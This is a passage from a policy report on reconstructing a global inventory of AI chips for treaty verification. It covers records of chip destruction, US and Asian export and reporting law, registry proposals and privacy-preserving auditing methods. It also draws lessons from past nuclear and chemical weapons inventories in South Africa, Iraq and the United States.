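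Old records matter more for counting chips than for measuring capacity. By the table's estimates, Nvidia's cumulative capacity was doubling about every 8 months in 2025, while its cumulative number of chips was doubling about every 16 months. Chips sold by the end of 2023 make up 23% of the chips but only 10% of the capacity. An inspector looking for individual chips would therefore have more old ones to find than their share of capacity implies.

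A small number of old chips can matter if someone has hidden them. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, so 51 of them would exceed that limit. They would cost less than $100,000 at the used price of $1,900 that Cao and colleagues found for the 40-gigabyte version.

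A hidden store of 10,000 A100s would be less than 0.02% of the world's capacity. If it ran at 40% of its rated speed, it could pass 10²⁴ operations in about nine days. Old chips are also harder to check remotely, since Nvidia's monitoring software reportedly doesn't work on Hoppers or the older A100s.

### Proving that a chip no longer exists

A disposal entry in an asset register is weak evidence that a chip was scrapped, because an owner who wants to hide chips can report them as scrap. Cooper notes that US accounting rules don't require companies to list a server's components separately, so the entry may not list the chip at all.

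A recycler's certificate of destruction is better evidence, but only if it lists serial numbers. A certificate for "four tonnes of electronic equipment" could cover almost any hardware. Companies have a strong reason to document the destruction of disks, which hold customers' data. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so companies have less reason to demand proof that GPUs were destroyed. The recycler also has a motive to cheat, because a working A100 is worth far more than its scrap. No one seems to have published an audit comparing recyclers' certificates with the AI chips they received, so the certificates' reliability is hard to judge.

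Repair records have a similar weakness. A log may list a card as dead when its chip still works, as happened with Titan's defective cards. A repair shop with the right equipment might be able to move such a chip to a new board.

The strongest proof that a chip was destroyed would be for an inspector to switch it on, run the cryptographic check, record the serial number and watch a machine shred the logic dies. Without the check, an owner could shred replicas instead, like those in the alleged Supermicro scheme. A chip that won't switch on can't pass the check, so a laboratory would have to open a sample of the broken ones.

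Failure rates can help inspectors decide which claims to question. An owner who has run 100,000 H100s for three years should have lost about 2,400 at Delta's rate, or at most about 9,000 at 3% a year. If the owner says 20,000 failed, inspectors should ask for the serial numbers and the swap log.

Inspectors can't witness the destruction of chips that owners scrapped years ago, so the cautious choice is to list any chips without good documents separately, as chips that may still exist. If owners had no good documents for any of their losses, that list would contain about 150,000 Nvidia chips at a loss rate of 1% a year, or almost 1.5 million at 10%.

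## Who could legally open the confidential records?

The US government can already demand most of the records companies keep about AI chips exported under its rules. Its powers over chips sold inside the United States are more scattered, although most of the world's AI computing capacity is there. No US rule requires companies to report who holds each AI chip.

### Export records

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping* (2021) covers which export papers companies must keep and how officials can inspect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention* requires companies to keep them for five years, counted from the latest of several dates, which include the export, any known resale or diversion abroad, and the end of the transaction. A company that exported an A100 in early 2021 and never learned what happened to it may already have destroyed the file. The first H100s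 shipped in late 2022, so companies can start destroying the files on them in late 2027.

Once an agency asks for the records, a company may not destroy them without permission. Sending that request early would take very little effort, even if nobody read the files for years.

The US government also claims export control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that new regulations in November 2026 kept this worldwide scope. A sale of these chips from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore falls under US export law, but the law doesn't cover a server maker in Texas selling to a data center in Ohio, because the server never leaves the country.

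One export rule depends on domestic sales. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, companies can sell certain chips to China, but a product's shipments to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to those US customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. Officials need the domestic total to check the cap, but they don't need to know who has the chips.

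### What foundries have to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, comes closest to opening TSMC's order book. It requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip and to get a licence to ship it anywhere. They can avoid this if a trusted company designed the chip, or if a trusted packaging firm confirms that it has few enough transistors.

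The rule originally named 33 "approved" designers. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries could be "authorized" for a limited time. For each authorized designer, the foundry must send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a quarterly report giving the product name, model number if known, and quantity sold of each of the designer's restricted AI chips. This is almost exactly the information an investigator would want for counting production.

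But the approved designers are exempt, and they design nearly all the AI chips outside China. The original list included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Broadcom and Marvell. BIS wanted the reports to cover companies it knew less about, which makes sense for catching another intermediary like Sophgo, but an inventory based on the reports would miss nearly all of these chips. Alchip, one of Amazon's design partners, was not on the list, so a few Trainium orders could appear in the reports if BIS treats Alchip as the designer.

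BIS said it could impose reporting requirements on approved companies that raise national security concerns. Extending the quarterly reports to all approved designers would probably be the easiest way to get an official production count, because the forms and procedures already exist. The reports would still leave out memory, and they would not show who received a chip after the foundry's customer.

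### Powers that reach domestic sales

Customs files cover many of the AI chips in the United States, because most AI servers there were imported. Importers generally have to keep their entry records for five years. CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* gives the same period for everyone involved in an export, from the seller to the carrier. Import files usually don't show where chips went after they reached the importer, because a resale from one American cloud company to another would create no customs record.

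Tax records can last longer, because a company that deducts the cost of a server over several years has to be able to prove when it bought and disposed of the server. It therefore needs those records for as long as it owns the hardware, and usually for a few years more. The Internal Revenue Service can summon these records to check a tax return, but US law tightly restricts how it can share them with other agencies.

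Auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years, and the securities regulator can obtain them in an investigation. An auditor normally tests only a sample of the equipment, enough to judge whether the accounts are materially correct. A few thousand missing GPUs might not make Microsoft's accounts materially wrong. These rules largely do not cover private companies, including many neoclouds.

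The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically, has provided the broadest power over domestic records. BIS has used it to make companies answer surveys about American industry. In October 2023 President Biden used it to order companies to report the location and total computing power of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rating. BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the agency issued a final rule.

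The government could use a mandatory survey to request domestic ledgers from Nvidia, the server makers and the hyperscalers, as long as the law authorizing it remains in force. A company might object that an inventory for a treaty has little to do with national defense. Congressional committees could also subpoena records. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang on December 1.

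### Taiwan and South Korea

Companies in Taiwan and South Korea hold the most useful records, and their governments have the most direct authority over those records. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers for which exporters need a permit. Its prosecutors can also examine export papers, as the August 2026 indictments over forged server documents suggest. But when TSMC sends dies to another company's packaging plant in Taiwan, the dies don't cross a border, so investigators would need records from both companies.

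South Korea has a similar permit system. Most Korean-made HBM goes abroad to be packaged, so export files should cover much of it, though they probably don't record which chip each stack was for. South Korea also protects some memory technology as "national core technology", which companies can't freely send abroad. A count of stacks may not fall under that law, but yields and process data might.

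During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers to voluntarily provide details of their stocks, orders and customers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix replied but withheld confidential customer information. This suggests that an investigator would get further with the Taiwanese and South Korean governments' help than through a US request to the companies. Because the request was voluntary, the episode doesn't show how the companies would respond to a legal order.

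### Tracking law in December 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for AI chip exports worldwide, with exceptions for lower-risk sales. The main compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the congressional audit agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that month that it would drop the rule, and formally repealed it on November 19, 2026. BIS never enforced the rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule would have created official files on many more exports, but none on sales within the United States.

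The November 2026 rule that repealed it also creates new records. The rule requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Shipments to American companies' data centers there don't need a licence, but exporters must report them. BIS should therefore learn about new chips in those countries whether or not the buyer is American.

A separate part of the rule covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster reports that data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

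Those applications could reveal chips sold years ago, which is unusual for an export rule. They won't cover data centers with no Chinese customers. The law firm also calls some of the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable".

The Chip Security Act would go further, but it was not yet law on December 5, 2026. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added other options, including on-site inventories and certificates from American companies that all their chips were accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

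*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March 2026 version of the act. That version extends the deadline from 180 days to a year and lets Commerce choose among inspections, location checks and other mechanisms. It also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and end user. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could later help to verify a treaty. That seems right, although even a mandatory record would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

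Supporters want to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Representative Huizenga offered chip security language for the defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing at least four chip-export bills in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed the Chip Security Act as one of three bills under consideration for the defense bill.

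Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, but congressional leaders had not yet released the text. If the committee's version became law in late December 2026, the first tracking requirements could come as late as December 2027.

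### Three proposals for a registry

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a chip-owner directory as part of a system for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Inspectors would record each AI chip when it left the factory and then track its ownership. They would know which chips each owner had to account for, and nobody could collect enough unrecorded chips for a large training run.

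The registry proposed by researchers at CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has a narrower purpose. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommends it for US export enforcement. BIS would learn who held exported chips and could then inspect a sample of the owners. This registry would be easier to set up than an international system, but there would be little reason for it to include chips that stay in the United States.

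Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. The registry would show how much computing power each country and company has, including domestic holdings.

| Proposal | What it would record | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip and its successive owners | An inspectorate that the parties to an agreement accept |
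| CNAS and IAPS | Exported chips and who holds them | BIS |
| Sastry and colleagues | Every transfer of an advanced AI chip | An international body |
| Chip Security Act, committee version | Location and end user of exported chips, if Commerce chooses | US Commerce Department |

All of these work best for new chips, because they depend on someone reporting a production run, a sale or an export. A company that bought 10,000 H100s in 2023 and has kept them in the same building would have nothing new to report. To cover chips like these, governments would have to order owners to declare what they already hold, then compare the declarations with old sales ledgers. They should secure the ledgers first, because owners can file false declarations at any time, and the Nvidia records from 2022 needed to check them may not survive much longer.

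### Confidentiality objections and possible replies

Chip companies have good reasons to guard these records. TSMC's lot records show its yields, and Nvidia's ledger shows what each customer pays. Secrecy has already hindered export enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its January 2025 rule that contracts could stop a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, even though the file might show that a chip was restricted. The agency therefore based its test on the manufacturing process and transistor count, which reveal much less than the design.

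An inventory could limit disclosure in a similar way by using audited totals. An auditor would read TSMC's lot records on site and report only the number of good chips of each model delivered to each customer. Checking those records against HBM deliveries also requires the number of failed packages, which would reveal the yield, so the auditor could do that calculation privately and report only the unexplained difference. This would protect trade secrets well, but totals can't show which chip is missing.

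Sampling would allow more detailed checks. A company could calculate a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from its complete ledger and give it to inspectors. If the company later changed the ledger, the code would no longer match. Inspectors would then choose 300 entries at random and ask the company to reveal only those. With a standard design called a Merkle tree, the company can prove that an entry belongs to a ledger of a million by supplying about 20 other codes, without showing the rest. A sample of 300 will probably include a false entry if 1% of the entries are false, as with the Hopper owners' lists, but if only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling would not detect chips that the company left off the ledger.

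Encrypted matching can help to find those chips by comparing two companies' lists. It isn't enough for Nvidia and an assembler to scramble their serial numbers with the same public formula, because someone could scramble every possible number and look for matches. If the serials had 13 digits, a computer testing 10 billion a second would need only about 17 minutes. In a safer method, Nvidia chooses a secret number *a* and the assembler a secret number *b*. Each company turns a serial *x* into a number *H(x)*, raises it to its secret power using modular arithmetic, and sends the result to the other, which applies its own power. The order makes no difference:

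*(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ*

Identical serials produce identical results, so Nvidia and the assembler can find matches, but neither can read the other's unmatched entries. If Nvidia had sold 100,000 B300s and the assembler's list matched 99,200 of them, Nvidia could give investigators the 800 serials that had no match. The method fails if the assembler recorded only server numbers, and it can't detect a false entry that both companies agreed to make.

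Customers also have a privacy objection, because a list of a company's chips can reveal its plans before it announces them. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls and using privacy-preserving methods for the rest. A size threshold would spare universities and small businesses, but someone could evade it by splitting a large purchase among many small buyers. To prevent this, the registry would need to identify buyers that share an ultimate owner, which would require collecting more information about them.

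A central list of owners and addresses would also be valuable to thieves, spies and military planners. Owners could keep the detailed lists themselves, with only the commitments stored centrally, so that someone who stole the central file would learn very little. But an official who found a smuggled GPU would then have to ask several companies to search their files instead of looking up its serial number immediately. An agency could keep board serial numbers and first buyers in one database and exact addresses in another, with separate access rules.

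Extraterritorial reach is the hardest objection to answer with technology. Foreign governments may not accept an American agency collecting their companies' records, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Each government could instead collect the records itself and share audited totals or the results of matching them. That would probably work for TSMC and SK Hynix, but foreign inspectors would have much less reason to trust totals from SMIC and CXMT.

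## What happened when nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors rebuilt inventories?

Since 1991, officials have tried several times to work out how much weapons material a country made in the past. Three cases are well documented: South Africa's enriched uranium, Iraq's chemical weapons and the United States' own plutonium. The investigators had much better access than anyone outside the chip companies has today, but some questions still stayed open for years.

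### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors distinguish correctness (everything a country declared is really there) from completeness (the country declared everything it has). Counting the 10,000 GPUs that an owner has declared in a data center tests correctness, but it can't show whether the owner has another 5,000 in a warehouse.

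The IAEA used to concentrate on checking that what states declared was correct. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that this approach repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, the former inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled what the IAEA concluded from Iraq and North Korea: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

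It is much harder to check from inside the inspection system whether an inventory is complete. According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries, and its routine inspections did not prompt any of those investigations. Tips from intelligence agencies prompted three of them, and in the fourth country, Iraq, the IAEA had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

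### Why a balance rarely comes out at zero

Inspectors compare records with stocks using one formula:

*unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Production counts as a receipt. A positive result means that inspectors found less than the books predict.

Suppose a uranium plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. It should have 120 kg left, but its staff measure 118 kg. If each of the four measurements has a typical error of 0.3%, the errors are 0.3, 3, 2.9 and 0.4 kg, and together they give a typical error of:

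*√(0.3² + 3² + 2.9² + 0.4²) ≈ 4.2 kg*

A difference of 2 kg is therefore normal, so a theft of 2 kg would be hard to notice. The plant will seem to gain material about as often as it seems to lose it.

Small biases become more important over time. If a scale reads 0.1% too high on receipts of 1,000 kg a year, the books overstate the inventory by 1 kg after one year and 50 kg after 50 years. Random errors partly cancel, so errors of 4.2 kg a year would typically add up to only about 30 kg over the same 50 years.

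Chips don't have this problem because they are counted rather than weighed. The difference for counted items should be zero, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, and any other result means that something is wrong and needs investigating. The 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's balance can't result from measurement error, but they could result from a mistake in someone's records.

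### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa made highly enriched uranium for bombs at a pilot plant near Pretoria from the late 1970s until about 1990. It then secretly dismantled its weapons and melted down the uranium, and it accepted IAEA inspections in September 1991. Its first declaration listed the uranium but did not mention the weapons.

The inspectors wanted to know whether the plant had made more than South Africa declared. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but that many files dating back to the mid-1970s had survived. They included accounts, operating logs and, from 1980, records of the plant's electricity consumption.

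The team first tried to balance the plant's uranium-235, the part of natural uranium that bombs need. The amount that entered the plant should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the depleted uranium left over. The two sides didn't match, probably because the staff had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal program for measuring the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. Chipmakers might treat rejected dies and failed packages the same way.

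The IAEA also estimated how much the plant could have produced. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a specialist who worked on the estimate describes reconstructing 15 years of operation from the logs, allowing for losses, and reaching a total before he knew what South Africa had declared. The match between his total and the declaration is much more convincing because he couldn't have adjusted his assumptions to fit. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Hopper sales wasn't independent in this way, since Epoch based its price assumptions partly on Nvidia's own figure.

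By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out more than 150 inspections and examined many thousands of operating records. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) says the pilot plant's discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have made. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made uranium for power stations, was still unresolved.

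The IAEA's reports don't give the quantities, but *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that the pilot plant produced about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors and South African staff later spent years measuring small amounts in thousands of waste drums, which raised the declared stock slightly. The main question had taken two years to answer, but the broadest, whether all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, took almost two decades. The IAEA did not reach that conclusion until its statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

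The uranium account was also more reliable than the explanation that came with it. In 1992 the inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. In March 1993 South Africa's president revealed the former weapons program, and the IAEA's next report described two shafts at the site, completed in 1976 and 1977 for nuclear tests that never took place. A chip inventory could likewise have the right total without showing what the chips were for.

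### Iraq's chemical weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice and copy any record. Iraq declared that in January 1991 it had held 127,941 bombs, shells, rockets and warheads made for chemical or biological agents, most of them empty. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* divides them into three groups:

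| What Iraq said happened to them | Declared | Accounted for or accepted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the war | 56,281 | 56,311 | |
| Destroyed in the war | 41,998 | about 34,000 | about 2,000 empty munitions and 550 filled shells |
| Destroyed by Iraq without inspectors | 29,662 | about 13,660 | 15,900 empty munitions and about 100 filled ones |

The figures for munitions destroyed in the war don't add up. About 5,400 are in neither of the last two columns, and UNSCOM doesn't explain why.

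The first row looks almost perfect only because errors in opposite directions cancel. Inspectors found 425 more empty rockets than Iraq had declared, 156 fewer rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin, and 208 fewer shells filled with mustard agent. UNSCOM blamed such discrepancies on the difficulty of counting large piles. The row also includes 15,616 shells that, according to Iraqi documents, Iraq had converted to ordinary ammunition, though UNSCOM had seen only 1,779 of them.

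Most of the open cases arose because no independent observer had watched the destruction. Iraq showed UNSCOM inspectors metal ingots and said they were 15,000 melted rockets, but the inspectors couldn't verify this from the ingots. Shredded GPUs would have the same weakness as evidence of destruction.

The account of bulk chemicals was mostly better. Of the 412.5 tonnes of chemical agents that Iraq said it had held outside munitions, 411 tonnes were destroyed under supervision. The other 1.5 tonnes were VX, a nerve agent that Iraq said it had poured on the ground. Samples from the site contained traces consistent with VX, but they couldn't show how much had been there. Calculations indicated that 5,650 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons should have remained, but Iraq declared 3,915. Iraq attributed the gap to poor records, spills and leaks.

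UNSCOM did much better at discovering what Iraq had hidden. Iraq first claimed to have done only laboratory research on VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a larger program, and the next year Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes. In 1997 inspectors identified another 325 pieces of production equipment. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, credits a combination of purchase records, document searches, interviews, defectors, former suppliers and chemical samples in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

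In March 2003, two weeks before the US-led invasion, UNMOVIC still listed open questions about Iraq's weapons in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It recovered 53 old chemical munitions, all apparently made before the Gulf War. Former officials gave conflicting accounts of about 500 missing shells, and nobody has established what happened to them.

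The large unexplained difference was therefore mostly a record-keeping problem, not a hidden arsenal. But Iraq had lied about VX, so inspectors had good reason not to accept its explanations. Anyone who finds 50,000 chips missing from a balance should expect the same difficulty in telling poor records from concealment. UNMOVIC warned that when a country destroys or hides its documents, the result may be "ambiguities that may never be resolved satisfactorily."

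### The US plutonium account

In 1996 the US government published an account of all the plutonium it had produced or acquired for its own programs since 1944. It owned the material, and its investigators had access to secret files and no reason to deceive themselves. The account was still 2.8 tonnes short, about 2.5% of the total. That would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kg each, a common planning figure.

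The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) updates the figures:

| Plutonium, in tonnes | To 1994 | To 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used, decayed, discarded or sent elsewhere | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Secret transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock expected from the books | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock on hand | 99.5 | 95.4 |
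| Unexplained difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The difference fell by 0.4 tonnes because workers recovered plutonium while emptying and closing old facilities. The department thinks much of the rest is in its waste. By 2009 it had written off 7.8 tonnes as waste but estimated that its waste contained 9.7 tonnes. The extra 1.9 tonnes would account for most of the remaining 2.4-tonne difference.

The waste estimate is uncertain. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary figure of 12.7 tonnes discarded by 2009. That is 4.9 tonnes more than in the government's records, and this gap is twice the size of the unexplained difference. If the higher figure is right, the government probably also underestimated how much plutonium it had made. The department acknowledges that production and waste figures are especially uncertain for the years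 before 1970, when its measurements were poorer.

As in South Africa, the worst records were for discarded material, and records of scrapped chips will probably have the same weakness.

### Baker's plan for chip accounts

In an annex to his study of nuclear verification, Baker describes how inspectors could check chip accounts with methods that nuclear treaties already use. Countries would report every cutting-edge AI chip and chipmaking machine, with its location and a unique identifier. They would have to keep data center chips in approved places, such as factories, data centers and storage sites.

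Baker then describes ways a country could cheat. A factory might report fewer chips than it made, so inspectors would put instruments on its machines, monitor its purchases of materials and check what left the site. An owner might move chips out of a data center, so inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. A recycler might keep chips it claimed to have destroyed, so an inspector would watch the destruction, or the owner would have to store old chips until they were obsolete. Satellite images, equipment purchases, informants and short-notice visits would help find secret sites.

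Baker estimates that a country would have to get past at least five layers of detection to use many chips at undeclared locations. He tentatively considers the system "highly reliable", partly because the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures. This seems optimistic for an untried system, and some of the layers overlap. For instance, several depend on countries allowing inspectors into chip factories.

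Random checks would be cheap, though. A slightly simplified version of Baker's formula is:

*chips to examine = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)*

Here *N* is the number of chips on the list, *M* is the number missing or altered, and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one of those. Nvidia sold roughly 11 million AI chips from 2022 to 2025. Inspectors would need to examine about 2,500 of them to have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing. If only 1,000 were missing, they would need to examine about 25,000. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine around 140,000 items a year, as well as 25,000 seals.

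These samples come from a list of declared chips, so they test only correctness. Baker's searches for secret sites could find some undeclared chips, but he doesn't explain in his annex how to check the number made before the treaty began. Newly installed instruments can't measure a machine's past output, so inspectors would need something closer to the South African method, using old production records to work out how many chips should be on the first list.

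### How well the comparison holds

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check, while no comparable method can detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty about what AI systems may do, but not for a chip inventory, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

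Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted instead of weighed, which removes the risk of misreading a scale. Serial numbers also let inspectors recheck individual items, which UNSCOM couldn't easily do with rockets. South Africa had numbered some of its weapon components, and inspectors found that the numbers on the surviving ones matched the logbooks. About three-quarters of the Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to 2025 were sold in 2024 and 2025, so many of the people who made and shipped them should still be around to explain the records.

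The number of chips makes them difficult to account for. Nvidia's 11 million chips are about 85 times the number of items Iraq declared. An error of 2.5%, as in the US plutonium account, would leave about 270,000 chips unexplained. Even an error of 0.1% would leave 11,000 unexplained, two-thirds as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

Private ownership need not be a major obstacle, since the IAEA already inspects many private nuclear companies. But a chip investigation would need cooperation from far more owners than the South African one, which got most of its records from two state organizations. UNSCOM had stronger legal powers in Iraq than the IAEA had in South Africa, yet its inventory had larger gaps, mainly because Iraq often didn't cooperate with inspectors as South Africa had.

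Gaps in old records matter less for chips than for plutonium. Plutonium lost in 1960 could still go into a bomb today, but old chips quickly become a small share of the world's computing power.

Chips are much harder to detect at a distance than uranium or nerve agents, which leave traces. In 1998, inspectors found VX residue on fragments of warheads that Iraq had destroyed seven years earlier. An unplugged GPU leaves no such residue. Running chips use electricity and give off heat, but 10,000 H100s need only about 15 megawatts, and sites that small are easy to miss.

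Chip inspectors would therefore depend more on records, and their main advantage is that suppliers hold many of the best ones. UNSCOM couldn't fully verify Iraq's production before 1988, partly because Iraq's foreign suppliers hadn't provided enough evidence. For most AI chips, an investigator could get much of the equivalent evidence from TSMC and three memory makers.

Chips made entirely in China are the exception. Much like the IAEA in South Africa, inspectors there would have to use a factory's own logs to estimate how much it could have made. They could ask SMIC for its operating records and electricity bills, and make their estimate before seeing China's declaration. But the IAEA relied on help from the engineers who had run the South African plant, and the logs would be much harder to interpret without similar help from SMIC's engineers.

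## How complete could the reconstructed inventory be?

An outsider with only public data can estimate which companies have about 79% of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. If the ledgers were opened, investigators could probably use documents to link 81% to 95% of it to an owner. If owners then declared their chips, inspectors counted them and nobody hid any, the inventory could account for 90% to 99%. But even at 99%, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, as many as a large AI data center holds.

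### From chips sold to chips that exist

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table divides these among owners, then adjusts for chips missing from the sales figure and chips that no longer work.

| End of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.2–5.6 | Epoch estimate, calculated range |
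| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 9.2 | 7.9–10.6 | Epoch estimates, calculated range |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.1 | 0.7–1.1 | Epoch estimate, calculated range |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | Epoch estimate and interval |
| xAI | 0.55 | 0.55–0.9 | Epoch estimate, calculated range |
| Tesla | 0.12 | none | Company disclosure, September 2025 |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 | 0.29–1.6 | Epoch estimate and interval |
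| Other owners | 2.5 | 1.6–2.9 | Calculated remainder |
| **All chips sold** | **20** | **18–22** | Epoch estimate, calculated range |
| Designers Epoch doesn't track | +1.1 | 0–2.2 | Midpoint of Epoch's upper limit and zero |
| Unsold H20s and H200s | +0.8 | none | Press reports, converted |
| Broken or scrapped | −0.2 | 0.2–2.0 | Calculated from loss rates of 1% to 10% a year |
| **Working chips in existence** | **about 22** | **17–25** | Calculated |

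No row is a physical count. Tesla's figure comes closest to a measurement, but Tesla doesn't explain how it converts its chips to H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's narrow interval reflects its published GPU counts and power capacity. Epoch AI warns that a missing interval means it has no probability model for the figure, not that the figure is certain.

The calculated ranges are rougher than Epoch AI's intervals. Google's range adds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its Nvidia chips to Epoch's 90% interval for its TPUs, which is 3.1 million to 4.5 million. For the other four hyperscalers, the range is plus or minus 15%, which is about how much Epoch's two methods differ for Microsoft and Meta. The low figure for China uses the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. The high figure for xAI assumes that SpaceX was the unnamed company that Nvidia moved into its hyperscale group.

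Smuggled chips affect only the row for other owners, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it attributes to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI went to China. If Epoch's highest smuggling estimate is right, the other owners have 1.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.5 million.

The range for all chips sold combines the TPU interval with a 7% error in Nvidia's capacity, which is how far Epoch AI's estimate differed from Nvidia's own figures. The final range of 17 million to 25 million assumes that every adjustment is at its most extreme, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle than near either end. The largest adjustments, for untracked designers and retired chips, lack good evidence. Epoch says only that the chip families it tracks make up the "vast majority" of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

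### What opened records would add

The next table compares three levels of access. The percentages are shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. All are calculated from the rows above except the public-data percentages for location.

| | Public data | Vendor, foundry and server-maker ledgers | Ledgers, owners' declarations and physical counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | Within about 10% | Nearly exact, except for chips made in China | Nearly exact if China also opens its records |
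| Tied to a named owner | 79%, by estimate | 81–95%, by document | 90–99% if every state cooperates, 82–90% if China doesn't |
| Tied to a site | 46% (30–79%) of deployed capacity in December 2026 | First delivery address for most chips | Sites that inspectors have visited |
| Still working | Assumed | Known only for warranty replacements and repairs | Counted or tested by sample |

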